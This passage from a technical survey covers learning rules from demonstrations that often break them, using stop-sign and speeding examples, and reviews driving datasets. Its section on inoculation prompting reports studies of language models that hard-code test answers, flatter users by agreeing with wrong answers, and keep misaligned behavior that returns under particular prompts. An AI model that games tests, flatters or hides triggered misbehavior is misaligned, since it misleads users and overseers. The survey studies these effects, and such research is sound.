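|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Trusting the majority | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Lenient labels as weights | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Correct labels as weights | 1 | 0 | 100% |

Lenient labels remain a problem because there are so many violators that even small weights add up. For the clone to stop 95% of the time, each roll would need a weight below 0.012. The learner could instead discard every action scoring below 0.5, and the lenient labels would then work as well as the correct ones.

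The expert also has to choose the right drivers to label. Five drivers picked at random will include no law-abiding driver 31% of the time. The estimate of α would then be zero, and Wu and colleagues' weights, which divide by α, would be undefined. Labeling ten random drivers reduces this risk to 8%. Labeling at least one driver from each group that a mixture model finds would take less work.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

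If the learner knows who produced each demonstration, it can try to estimate how skilled each person is. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume that a demonstrator's actions are a mixture of the best policy and random choice:

P(a|s) = ρ · π(a|s) + (1 − ρ) / |A|,

where |A| is the number of possible actions and ρ is the demonstrator's expertise, from 0 for random to 1 for perfect. Their method, ILEED, estimates ρ and π together:

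1. It gives each demonstrator a list of skill levels and each situation a list of the skills it requires.
2. It combines the two lists into a value of ρ for that demonstrator in that situation.
3. It uses the formula to calculate how probable the recorded actions are under the current policy.
4. It adjusts the policy and both lists to make the recorded actions more probable, then repeats the calculation.

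Actions by someone with a low ρ have little effect on the policy, so ρ works much like a weight.

In one test, one competent demonstrator followed a trained policy 99% of the time, while nine others acted almost entirely at random. In a small grid with obstacles, where the maximum score was 1, behavioral cloning scored 0.18 and ILEED scored 0.91. Telling good demonstrators from bad ones can't explain the whole gap, because behavioral cloning scored only 0.63 even when all ten were competent.

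The gains were smaller with human data. Six people of varying ability operated a robot arm to place a nut on a rod. Averaged over seven selections of this data, ILEED succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 61.6% for a strong cloning method. When they used all of the data, both methods succeeded 78.0% of the time. ILEED also correctly ranked five groups of chess players by skill without seeing their ratings.

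ILEED could find one good demonstrator among ten because random actions, unlike violations for gain, have no consistent pattern. Suppose ten drivers always stop and 40 always roll through. The model can explain this in two ways. If rolling is the best policy, the 40 are perfect experts and the ten are choosing at random, which gives the data a probability of 1/2¹⁰. If stopping is the best policy, the 40 are choosing at random, which gives a probability of 1/2⁴⁰. The model therefore favors rolling by about a billion to one.

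*VILD* (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019) instead models each demonstrator as an expert whose mistakes scatter around the ideal action in a bell curve, and treats a narrow curve as a sign of skill. With ten simulated demonstrators of this kind, VILD scored 4,559 on Half-Cheetah, and the best competing method scored 1,244.

VILD did poorly in the later RIL-Co experiments, even when only 9% of the data was bad. The bad demonstrations there came from weaker agents rather than noisy experts. Tangkaratt and colleagues explain that a weak agent may do the same wrong thing every time, and VILD treats this consistency as a sign of skill. A driver who rolls through every stop sign at the same speed would count as an expert for the same reason.

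### The skilled driver who ignores the law

A skilled demonstrator may respect a norm less than an unskilled one does. For example, a courier might handle a van smoothly but never stop at empty junctions, while a new driver brakes jerkily but always stops. A method that infers skill from consistent behavior will learn more from the courier, which can do harm even when most drivers obey the law.

Suppose five couriers roll through a stop sign and seven new drivers stop. ILEED has estimated the couriers' expertise at 0.95 and the new drivers' at 0.5, based on their steering elsewhere. If it applies the same values at the stop sign, the best-fitting policy rolls through 61% of the time, compared with 42% for plain behavioral cloning. Beliaev and colleagues used a single expertise value per person in three of their four experiments. Their full model lets expertise vary between situations, but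 the demonstrations still contain no evidence that the couriers are wrong about stop signs.

Confidence labels can also confuse task success with following norms. *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had no human scores for running 2IWIL, so it used each demonstrator's normalized task reward instead. This is reasonable for a robot that only has to run fast, but it would give a courier's violations a high score if they sped up deliveries.

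Asking a labeler how well someone drives carries the same risk. It would be safer to ask separately how well the driver handles the car and whether they obey traffic laws, and to weight individual actions rather than people. The courier's steering could then keep a high weight while rolling through stop signs got none. RIL-Co can't make this distinction because it follows whichever behavior is more common.

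### Measuring the effect on the trained policy

The fourth source of weights is the trained policy itself. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration changes a robot's chance of success:

1. They clone a policy from all the demonstrations.
2. They run it a number of times and score each run 1 for success or −1 for failure.
3. For every action in these runs, they estimate how much more probable it would have been if a given demonstration had counted slightly more in training.
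4. They multiply these estimates by the score of the run and add them up, which gives the demonstration's influence on performance.
5. They remove the demonstrations with the lowest influence and train again.

The third step uses influence functions, which estimate the effect of a training example from the gradients of the loss, without retraining the policy for each example.

In one experiment, a robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a receptacle. In two thirds of the demonstrations, it slid the bin into place, and in the rest it picked the bin up and repositioned it first. Agia and colleagues then changed how the bin's weight was distributed, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. After CUPID curated the data, the robot succeeded in 84% to 88% of runs. CUPID overcame a majority of bad demonstrations because the failed runs showed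 which strategy was at fault.

In the stop sign example, CUPID's result depends on how the runs are scored. If an examiner scores a run as a failure when the car rolls through, the ten recorded stops have a positive influence and the 40 rolls a negative one. If success means arriving early, these influences reverse and CUPID removes the law-abiding drivers' demonstrations. Neither score measures the drivers' skill, so CUPID's ranking mixes skill with compliance only if the examiner's scores do.

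Lee, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Quality over Quantity*, use a similar calculation but replace the scored runs with a small validation set of desirable demonstrations. Their method, QoQ, works as follows:

1. It clones a policy from all the data.
2. For each recorded action, it calculates the gradient, which is the direction in which that action pushes the policy's parameters.
3. It compares this with the gradients of all the actions in the validation set and keeps the highest similarity as the action's score.
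4. It averages the scores over each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest averages.

In a simulated task, 100 demonstrations put a soda can in the correct bin and 100 failed to. With ten successful demonstrations as the validation set, 99.4% of the actions that QoQ kept came from successful demonstrations. The resulting policy succeeded 99.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best competing method. When a real robot learned to grasp a banana from demonstrations of which 40% were failures, the success rates were 86.7% with QoQ and 56.7% with the best competing method. In both cases the researchers specified how many successful demonstrations QoQ should keep, which a user may not know.

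*Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality* (2021) learns the demonstration weights and the policy together, adjusting the weights to improve a separate measure of the policy's quality. It too needs a measure that reflects the norm.

### How much bad data each method can take

| Method | What it relies on | Most bad data tested | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
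| 2IWIL | Confidence labels on 20% of the data | About 67% | No threshold found |
| RIL-Co | A good majority | 43% | The proof stops at 50% |
| ILEED | Mistakes that look random | 90% of demonstrators | No threshold found for random mistakes |
| VILD | Mistakes that follow a bell curve | 43% | Already poor at 9% if mistakes have another form |
| CUPID | Scored runs of the policy | 67% | No threshold found |
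| QoQ | A validation set of good demonstrations | 50% | No threshold found |

The percentages are hard to compare, because the bad data ranged from random actions to an unreliable way of moving a bin. None of these experiments used competent demonstrators who broke a rule for gain. A method that withstands 90% random behavior can fail with far fewer deliberate violations, as the courier example shows.

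### What filtering throws away

Removing bad demonstrations can also remove examples of situations that the policy must handle. Agia and colleagues measured this on three simulated tasks with demonstrations of mixed quality. For lifting an object, about 15% of the data was enough. In a harder two-arm task, training on less than a third of the data worked better than training on all of it. But in a task called Square, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse.

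Their experiment with the recycling bin shows how a filter can discard a minority of demonstrations that it should keep. Two other methods, which selected demonstrations partly or entirely by general signs of quality, rated the more varied pick-and-place demonstrations as inferior. The resulting policies kept sliding the bin and failing. A filter that selects for uniform behavior could likewise discard law-abiding drivers if, after stopping, some creep forward for a better view and others wait.

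Lee and colleagues found a different problem when they selected single actions rather than whole trajectories. The selection contained too many grasping movements and too few of the movements that lead up to them, and the policy succeeded less often. Selecting whole trajectories solved this, but it discards a lot of good behavior when violations are common. If 100 drivers each pass ten stop signs and each fails to stop at one, a filter that accepts only flawless trips discards every trip, including 900 lawful stops.

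Filtering can also remove justified exceptions, such as the driver whom a police officer waved through. QoQ could remove them if its validation set contained none. If an officer directs traffic in 3 of every 1,000 approaches, a validation set of ten random approaches has a 97% chance of containing no such case. None of the experiments above measured how many justified exceptions a filter removed.

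Filtering also overrepresents people who lose little by complying. Suppose two equally large groups of drivers respect the law equally, with a norm weight of 3. Retirees lose nothing by stopping, and commuters lose 2 units each time. Under the earlier choice model, retirees stop at 95% of empty junctions and commuters at 73%. On a route with five such junctions, 78% of the retirees' trips and 21% of the commuters' trips contain no violation. If a filter keeps only these trips, 79% of the remaining data comes from retirees.

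The remaining trips would all be lawful, but they would contain less rush-hour traffic, so the policy would have fewer examples of stopping when other drivers are impatient. Giving each remaining commuter trip 3.8 times the weight of a retiree's would restore the balance between the groups, but it could not bring back situations that appeared only in the trips the filter removed.

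## Training on violations that are labeled as violations

A designer can label the one violation in a trip and keep the whole trip, so that its lawful stops aren't discarded. A learner can then treat the violations as examples of what to avoid, or it can learn both kinds of behavior and produce the lawful kind when given the label for it. A designer can also add to the training data an instruction to break the rule, so that the violations look like obedience to that instruction, and remove the instruction after training. All of these methods require somebody who knows the norm, whereas a learner that watches sanctions gets its labels from the community.

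### Learning what to avoid

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extends maximum causal entropy IRL to failed demonstrations. The original method looks for the most random policy whose average features, such as speed or number of violations, match those of the successful demonstrations. The extended method also favors policies whose features differ from those of the failed demonstrations. The combined problem is still convex, so a solver can't get stuck in a poor local solution. On simulated and real-robot data, the extended method converged faster and generalized better than the original, especially with few successful demonstrations.

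As with rankings, the learner may also come to avoid harmless features that happen to accompany the violations.

SafeDICE, which Jang and colleagues published in 2023, doesn't need labeled successes. As *SafeMIL* (2025) describes this approach, the learner gets a few trajectories labeled as unwanted and many unlabeled ones of both kinds. It estimates how often the preferred policy would visit each situation and take each action there, then imitates that policy. In its simplest form, such an estimate is a subtraction:

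preferred = (unlabeled − α · unwanted) / (1 − α),

where α is the share of unwanted behavior in the unlabeled data. At the empty junction, if the labeled violations are all rolls and the learner uses the true α of 0.8, the subtraction leaves only stops, even though most drivers break the law. If the learner sets α to 0.6, equal numbers of stops and rolls remain, and its policy stops half the time.

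The labeled violations also have to cover every kind of violation in the data. If they show only cars rolling through stop signs, the subtraction won't remove speeding. *DexDICE* (2026), which introduces a competing method, reports that SafeDICE exceeded the safety limit on 20 of 38 tasks and attributes this to gaps in the unwanted examples. Three methods with access to the true reward and safety cost of every action stayed within the limit on 30 to 35 tasks, but earned noticeably less reward.

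*OSIL* (2026) also learns from a few unwanted trajectories. Its unlabeled trajectories all have high rewards but differ in safety cost, which makes them more like violations committed for gain than like the random mistakes in many other tests.

### Asking for good behavior

A label-conditioned policy takes the label as an extra input, so it learns π(a|s, label) instead of π(a|s). If the labels are correct, a policy trained at the empty junction always stops when given the lawful label and always rolls through when given the unlawful one. The unlawful trips can also help it learn to steer.

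An early application to language models was *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), by Korbak and colleagues. They scored each sentence or line of the training text, then put a "good" marker before those that reached a threshold and a "bad" marker before the rest. When the model is used, the text starts with the good marker. In their tests on toxicity and personal information, they also prevented the model from generating either marker.

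This method needs a label for every segment, so it is practical only if a program can do the scoring. Korbak and colleagues also found that the model lost some capability, and they suspect this was because their comparison text had no markers and so was unfamiliar to the model. When they introduced the markers during later fine-tuning instead, alignment and capability both dropped noticeably for the first 100 million tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word).

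Anyone who can supply the violation label can still get the bad behavior from the model. This is sometimes intended, as in *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which marks dual-use knowledge (knowledge with both beneficial and harmful applications) so that a model can answer hazardous questions only when the marker is present. Such access is harder to justify for a self-driving car, since it would let users make the car break the law.

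### Requesting the violation during training

For a language model, the demonstrations are example responses. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on these examples, which is behavior cloning with the prompt as the situation. Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts and omits that request when the model is used.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this on math answers written entirely in capitalized Spanish. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish". When prompted without the instruction, the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. When they repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, 75% of answers were in capitalized English when the prompt asked for concise answers, and 35% when it didn't. None of the training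 examples were in capitalized English.

Another experiment used a dataset that was half Spanish and half French. Ordinary fine-tuning produced a model that answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. Adding the instruction to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French. This dataset is closer to a mixture of lawful and unlawful drivers, because the unlabeled half shows the desired behavior.

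With the capitalized Spanish, by contrast, the model could return to English only because it had already learned English. Inoculation can therefore work even when every demonstration is a violation, but it relies on the model's existing behavior and does not recover the norm from the demonstrations. A driving policy trained from scratch on drivers who never stop would have no earlier, lawful behavior to return to.

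Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested the technique in four settings:

| Training examples | Request during training | Result without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Code that passes one visible test by hard-coding the answer | Write code that fails on other inputs | More correct code and less cheating |
| Restaurant reviews rated high only if they mention ambiance | Rate reviews with ambiance higher | Best request recovered most of the lost accuracy |
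| Praise for users whose math answers are always right | Behave as if the user is right | Less agreement with wrong answers, often with slightly worse math |
| Persuasive but toxic replies on Reddit | Write a mean reply | Less harassment with four of five requests |

In the coding test, two of the four requests produced a model that wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. All four requests did so when half the examples were correct. Training the model normally and adding a warning only when it was used generally helped less.

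The math examples resemble the stops at the busy junction. Agreeing with the user was always correct, so the data couldn't show whether a good assistant checks the answer or just agrees. The request gave a reason for agreeing, which the designer could later remove.

Inoculation needs only one sentence for a whole dataset, but the designer has to know which behavior that sentence should request. When Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, the models also became more likely to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this effect, but the models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. Tan and colleagues suggest that this may be because the instruction described general malice and didn't mention insecure code. Similarly, if a designer describes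 lawbreaking drivers only as "reckless", the trained car might drive more calmly but still roll through stop signs.

Wichers and colleagues found that applying inoculation to clean data did not significantly reduce performance on the main tasks, although training on clean Reddit replies made the model worse at following instructions. In two of the six models they tested, inoculation on contaminated data made the models more likely to comply with requests for the unwanted behavior. Preliminary experiments suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training.

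### Why a request might reduce learning

Training changes a model more when the model assigns the example a low probability. Suppose a model breaks a rule 1% of the time normally and 90% of the time when asked to. The training loss on a violation, −ln P, is 4.61 without the request and 0.11 with it. The request therefore leaves much less loss for training to reduce by changing the model's general behavior.

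*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the request's contribution as

A = log π₀(y|x, C_s) − log π₀(y|x, C₀),

where π₀ is the model before training, y is its response to input x, C_s is the prompt with the request and C₀ is the neutral prompt. In this example, A is 4.50. The training signal left over is the original signal minus a multiple of A.

Several experiments support this explanation. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt similar in form to a successful one, but which didn't mention the flaw in the code, gave no protection. After they taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, the prompt "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters worked less well. In four comparisons by Wichers and colleagues, requests that elicited more bad behavior before training tended to protect better, with correlations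 from 0.57 to 0.90.

The fifth comparison fits less well. None of the requests made the original Qwen 2 model cheat on coding tasks, yet they protected it during training. Wichers and colleagues attribute the lack of cheating to the model's inability to follow instructions. The requests may have raised the probability of cheating too little to show up in sampled answers, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

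Wording can also matter in ways that the explanation doesn't predict. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". In another test by Tan and colleagues, training on number lists from a model with a preference for owls passed on that preference. An instruction to hate owls prevented this, but an instruction to love birds didn't, so the word "owl" may have mattered more than whether the instruction explained the preference.

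A strong request may also be hard to find. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that requests often failed to produce the unwanted behavior in tests with harmful data, possibly because the original model refused them.

### When the suppressed behavior returns

A model could reduce its training error by learning to misbehave only when the request is present. It would then keep the behavior but pass tests that omit the request. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this pattern with several datasets.

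In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the format of those answers. Inoculating the model by adding a training instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying suppressed this in nine of ten runs. Using the same instruction after training brought the rate to nearly 100%, which was worse than no inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behavior back at substantial rates. Models trained on insecure code with inoculation gave misaligned answers even after the harmless prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

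*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) helps explain such odd triggers. Prompts that revived the behavior more strongly also produced internal activity closer to what the training request produced. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity in wording did. Replacing the request with an invented word doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), prompts that negated the request often still led to misaligned answers.

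The risk depends on how the training examples were made. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately false trivia answers and then restored the original request. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time when another model had written the examples and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the examples included written reasoning and 6.3% when the researchers removed it.

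These differences may partly explain a better result from Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% by using inoculation during reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. The model generated its own examples with reasoning, and the tests did not include the request used in training.

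Recordings of human drivers are more like examples written by another model. A driving policy inoculated against the drivers' violations might therefore roll through stop signs after a passenger says "don't ignore the stop signs", though these experiments didn't test a driving policy.

### Adding a few clean examples

If every training example includes a request for the unwanted behavior, the model gets no examples of good behavior without that request. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with stratified inoculation, which sets aside a small clean subset, 5% of the data in the main tests, and repeats it until it makes up 25% of the training examples. The clean examples get varied prompts without the request, and all other examples get the request.

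Across six combinations of models and behaviors, this suppressed the unwanted behavior better than plain inoculation and on average preserved more of the desired behavior. Training entirely on clean data suppressed the unwanted behavior even more, but required 20 times as many distinct clean examples.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares both methods on a sports task:

| Model and training | Unwanted behavior without the request (0–1) | Desired behavior kept | Unwanted behavior with the label |
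|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no inoculation | 0.887 | 89.7% | 54.2% |
| Qwen, plain inoculation | 0.285 | 19.3% | 43.9% |
| Qwen, stratified | 0.137 | 96.2% | 32.1% |
| OLMo, no inoculation | 0.425 | 49.5% | 1.7% |
| OLMo, plain inoculation | 0.424 | 25.8% | 13.9% |
| OLMo, stratified | 0.244 | 48.5% | 12.2% |

Unlike in most of the 2025 tests, plain inoculation did not reduce the unwanted behavior in OLMo, and it removed much of the desired behavior from both models. The stratified method did better on both measures, but supplying the label still brought back some of the unwanted behavior.

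Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced that remaining access by making the behavior depend on a password as well as the request. An operator could then remove the password from unauthorized users' messages. They did not search systematically for other prompts that might bring the behavior back.

They also tested wrong labels. Putting contaminated examples in the clean subset substantially increased the unwanted behavior, while adding the request to clean examples had little effect on suppression. A label-conditioned policy at the empty junction has the same asymmetry. When asked for lawful driving, it stops only 71% of the time if one in ten rolls is labeled lawful, but still stops every time if one in ten stops is labeled unlawful. Subtracting labeled violations is instead vulnerable to lawful stops labeled as violations. If one in ten labeled violations is really a lawful stop, the resulting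 policy stops only 60% of the time, even with the correct α of 0.8.

The errors in Dymkiewicz and colleagues' test were random. A labeler who mistakes a slow roll for a full stop would keep putting the same violation in the clean subset, and the repetition meant to strengthen good behavior would strengthen that violation too.

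## Traffic violations in recorded human driving

Most of the violators in the experiments so far were simulated, but real drivers also break rules in large numbers. In 2024, 43% of cars on British roads with a 30 mph limit exceeded it, according to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain* (2025). The same release gives figures for other roads:

| Road | Cars over the limit | Cars more than 10 mph over |
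|---|---|---|
| 20 mph roads (England only) | 76% | 10% |
| 30 mph roads | 43% | 4% |
| Undivided roads with a 60 mph limit | 9% | 1% |
| Motorways (70 mph) | 44% | 7% |

The figures come from automatic counters, which registered 598 million vehicles that year. The department chose sites without junctions, hills, sharp bends or speed cameras because it wanted to know how fast people drive when nothing slows them down. It expects less speeding across the whole network than at these sites. The 20 mph figure is the least representative, since it comes from a small number of through routes rather than quiet residential streets.

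These sites resemble the empty junction, because obeying the law there slows drivers down. But a low violation rate doesn't always mean that drivers respect the limit. On undivided 60 mph roads the average car traveled at 51 mph, so many drivers probably didn't want to go faster than 60. Articulated trucks are a clearer case. Only 2% of them broke their 60 mph limit on motorways, while 36% broke their 50 mph limit on undivided roads. The law requires these trucks to carry a device that holds them to 56 mph, which prevents the first violation but not the second. A learner that observed only motorways could mistake the device's effect for a norm that drivers follow.

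### Four driving datasets

Developers of self-driving cars train on trajectory datasets, which record the positions of all the vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around a sensor-equipped car or below a drone. Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024), in *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, searched four of them for violations. They cut the recordings into 11-second clips with ten positions per second and flagged every agent that crossed a fixed threshold. The table gives the results for the training sets, and for DeepUrban as a whole:

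| Dataset | Recorded from | Faster than 14 m/s | Crossed a solid line | Braked or accelerated harder than 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyft | Cars | 4.48% | 0.16% | 9.57% |
| nuPlan | Cars | 1.32% | 0.88% | 1.32% |
| Argoverse 2 | Cars | 6.32% | 0.78% | 11.66% |
| DeepUrban | Drones | 3.01% | 0.04% | 0.00% |

The validation sets, which developers hold back for testing, gave similar results except in nuPlan, where the rate of solid-line crossing doubled to 1.76%.

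These rates are far below the British ones, but the drivers were not necessarily more law-abiding. The median speed in every dataset was below 8 m/s (18 mph), and a car in slow traffic cannot speed. The researchers also define agents to include pedestrians and cyclists, who would lower the percentages if the totals include them. Each clip also lasts only 11 seconds, a small part of a trip. If a driver has a 0.78% chance of crossing a solid line in each clip, independently of the others, about 72% of half-hour trips will contain at least one crossing.

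For the speed column, Kurenkov and colleagues used a single threshold of 14 m/s (about 31 mph) instead of the posted limits, to match typical urban limits in Germany and the United States. On the English 20 mph roads, this threshold would flag at most 10% of cars, although 76% were speeding. On a free-flowing motorway, it would flag nearly all cars, even though most were within the limit. The percentages therefore depend partly on how many fast roads each dataset covers.

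Sensor noise can also look like a violation. The researchers calculated speed by dividing the distance between consecutive positions by the 0.1 seconds between them, so an error of 10 centimeters can make 13.5 m/s look like 14.5 m/s. Acceleration is even more sensitive because it is calculated from the difference between two speeds, so an error of 3 centimeters in one position can produce an apparent 6 m/s². Few drivers brake that hard in any given 11 seconds, so the table's last column is a rough gauge of noise. Its values are highest for Argoverse 2 and Lyft, which also have the most apparent speeding.

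Some of the errors are obvious. The Lyft dataset contains speeds of almost 100 m/s (360 km/h) and cars more than 3 meters over a solid line, probably because the software misjudged their heading or size. Kurenkov and colleagues recommend filtering such datasets before training. Removing everything above a threshold can clean the data, but it doesn't show how many of the removed cases were real violations.

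### Speeding against the posted limit

Bogdoll, Nekolla and colleagues (2022), in *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior*, compared each car with the limit for its own lane. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which the self-driving company Waymo recorded in six American cities and which includes speed limits in its maps. Instead of a yes-or-no answer, they gave each car a degree of conformity:

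conformity = min(1, limit / speed)

A car at or below the limit scores 1, and a car doing 40 mph in a 30 mph zone scores 0.75. The average was 0.967. Drivers kept strictly to the limit more than 60% of the time, and scores below 0.75 were rare. If 40% of the measurements were over the limit, the average excess among them was about 9%, or roughly 33 mph in a 30 mph zone. (Bogdoll and colleagues describe a score of 0.75 as 25% over the limit, but their formula makes it 33%.)

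A violation rate of up to 40% is close to the British figures and well above those of Kurenkov and colleagues. Much of the difference arises because Bogdoll and colleagues left out every vehicle traveling below 80% of the limit, to exclude parked cars and traffic jams. This left 4.4 million data points, compared with 14.3 million in their analysis of following distance, which excluded only vehicles below 5 km/h. If the speed analysis had kept a similar number, at most about 12% would have been over the limit, because the slower vehicles were all within the limit.

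Both rates are correct. The higher one measures how often drivers speed when they can, which is more informative about the norm. The lower one is closer to the rate in a behavior cloning algorithm's training data, which usually includes the traffic jams too.

### Red lights that may have been green

Detecting red-light running requires data on the color of the light. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset*, found that 71.7% of the signal states in that dataset were missing or unknown, mainly because a car's cameras capture only the lights for its own approach. Other states were wrong. In one scene, several cars start from a standstill and cross the line while the recorded light stays red. With the original data, the estimated rate of red-light running was 15.7%.

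The researchers repaired the signals with a program that works in four steps:

1. It finds intersections with traffic lights by looking at how lanes split and merge on the map.
2. It estimates each light's color from nearby vehicles. A car that approaches the line at high speed without braking suggests a green light, while cars that brake or wait suggest a red one.
3. It replaces the recorded color if the evidence from the vehicles is strong enough.
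4. It makes the lights consistent with the standard American signal sequence, which never gives conflicting movements a green light together.

After the repair, the rate fell to 2.9%. Yan and colleagues treat this as evidence that the repair worked, which is plausible because many of the original states were clearly wrong. But 2.9% doesn't independently measure how often people run red lights, because the method looks for signal states that most vehicles obey. If a lone driver speeds through a red light, the program could label the light green and erase the violation. A learner using the repaired data to find out whether people stop at red lights would partly be learning the researchers' assumption that they do.

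Recording the signals separately avoids this circularity. For *SinD 2.0*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) filmed six Chinese intersections from drones for 22.8 hours and matched the timing of the lights to the trajectories of about 53,000 road users. They label traffic violations separately from safety-critical events, in which two road users come within three seconds of colliding or pass through the same spot within three seconds of each other. The two labels often differ because a driver can roll through an empty junction illegally without endangering anyone, and two cars can come dangerously close while obeying the law.

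### How a law becomes a machine check

A program can't apply a traffic law until somebody rewrites it in terms of things that the recording contains. Researchers often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen and when. In this language, a simple version of the stop-sign rule would be:

G(enters → O[0, 5 s](at_line ∧ speed < 0.1 m/s))

G means "at every moment", O[0, 5 s] means "at least once in the last five seconds", and ∧ means "and". The formula requires that whenever a car enters the junction, it was almost stationary at the stop line at some point in the previous five seconds.

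The formula's logic is easier to specify than its terms, called predicates. These require a map that locates the stop line, a distance that counts as "at the line", and a speed that counts as stopped. With ten positions per second, an error of 2 centimeters makes a stationary car appear to move at 0.2 m/s, so the formula could classify a full stop as a violation. Raising the threshold to 0.5 m/s would fix this but would also accept a car that never quite stops. Bogdoll and colleagues used one position per second to save computing time, but at that rate a half-second stop would fall between two samples about half the time.

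*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) translates German rules for divided highways into formal rules and finds that the regulations leave gaps, especially in the definitions of predicates. The paper fills these gaps by repeatedly testing its definitions on recorded traffic, and reports that people broke the resulting rules to varying degrees. Testing on recorded traffic makes the definitions more realistic, but if researchers loosen a definition whenever too many drivers fail it, the formal rule will drift toward what drivers already do.

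The rule on following distance shows how much depends on the translation. German law requires enough space to stop if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly, but doesn't give a number. Bogdoll and colleagues used three seconds, a common American recommendation, and scored each driver by the share of that distance they kept. The average was 0.867. Just over half of the drivers kept the full distance, and almost 80% scored above 0.75, which corresponds to a gap of 2.25 seconds. Under the two-second rule in the British Highway Code, most drivers in this larger group would count as compliant. (The lowest scores are less reliable, because many came from overlapping vehicle detections.)

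A tolerance has a similar effect. Ignoring the first 10 mph over the limit lowers the violation rate on British 30 mph roads from 43% to 4%. Measuring the degree of conformity avoids choosing a single cutoff. Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for continuous measurements, can also be used to calculate the margin by which a driver keeps or breaks a rule. But a designer who wants to discard the violations still has to choose a cutoff.

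Labels written for people leave some of these decisions to judgment. *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?* (2026) has separate labels for failing to stop fully at a stop sign, turning on red without a full stop, and running a red light. Its label for exceeding a posted speed limit applies only when both the limit and the excess are clearly visible. This restriction should prevent false accusations but will miss speeding wherever no sign is in view.

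A program that checks driving against a traffic rule needs the rule's exceptions encoded as well as the rule itself, or it will count every lawful exception as a violation. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites temporal-logic versions of interstate and intersection rules, as well as work on checking compliance when a rule has formal exceptions.

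### Gain, error, courtesy and necessity

Trajectories record only movement, so even an accurate count of violations doesn't show why drivers broke the rule. They may have wanted to save time, made a mistake, made room for someone else, or had no reasonable alternative.

Patterns across many drivers can reveal that some break traffic laws for their own benefit. On British 30 mph roads, 42% of cars exceeded the limit during the day and 56% at night. On undivided 60 mph roads, the share rose from 8% during the day to 22% at night. The Department for Transport suggests that lighter traffic at night may allow more speeding. This would be consistent with drivers speeding when they can benefit from it. Fatigue or a different mix of drivers could also contribute, and the pattern doesn't identify any particular driver's motive.

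Drivers often give reasons for speeding other than personal gain. The department also reports a survey by the RAC, a British motoring organization, in which drivers who admitted to speeding could choose up to three reasons. On 20 mph roads, 52% said the limit was inappropriate for the road. On motorways, 39% said they matched the speed of other drivers. People may prefer to give respectable reasons rather than admit impatience. But if these answers are honest, the first group rejects the legal norm and the second follows a competing one, even though their recorded speeds could be identical.

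Errors are hard to identify from movement alone. If a car brakes hard and slides past a red light, the driver probably noticed the light too late. But a driver who crosses at a steady speed may have been distracted or may have decided not to stop. Telling these apart would require a recording of where the driver was looking, which drones and other cars' sensors normally can't provide.

Courtesy is easier to recognize when the person who benefits is in the recording. German law forbids crossing a solid line and requires a gap of 1.5 meters when overtaking a cyclist in town. If a lane is 3.25 meters wide, a cyclist takes up the outer meter, and a car is 1.8 meters wide, the car has to cross the line by about a meter to leave that gap. The driver can obey both rules only by staying behind the cyclist. A driver who crosses the line to overtake breaks one rule to save time but still leaves the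 cyclist the required gap. A driver who cared only about time could have passed inside the lane, leaving the cyclist at most 45 centimeters. A program that checks only for solid-line violations would flag the driver who left enough room and miss the one who passed dangerously close.

Whether a violation was necessary also depends on what else is in the scene. *SinD 2.0* annotates narrow drivable areas and blocked views, which could help a program separate a forced maneuver from a shortcut. A driver may cross a solid line because a broken-down van leaves no other way forward, or to jump a queue of waiting cars. Either recording would show a car crossing the line to pass a stationary vehicle, and a clip of 9 or 11 seconds may end before that vehicle moves.

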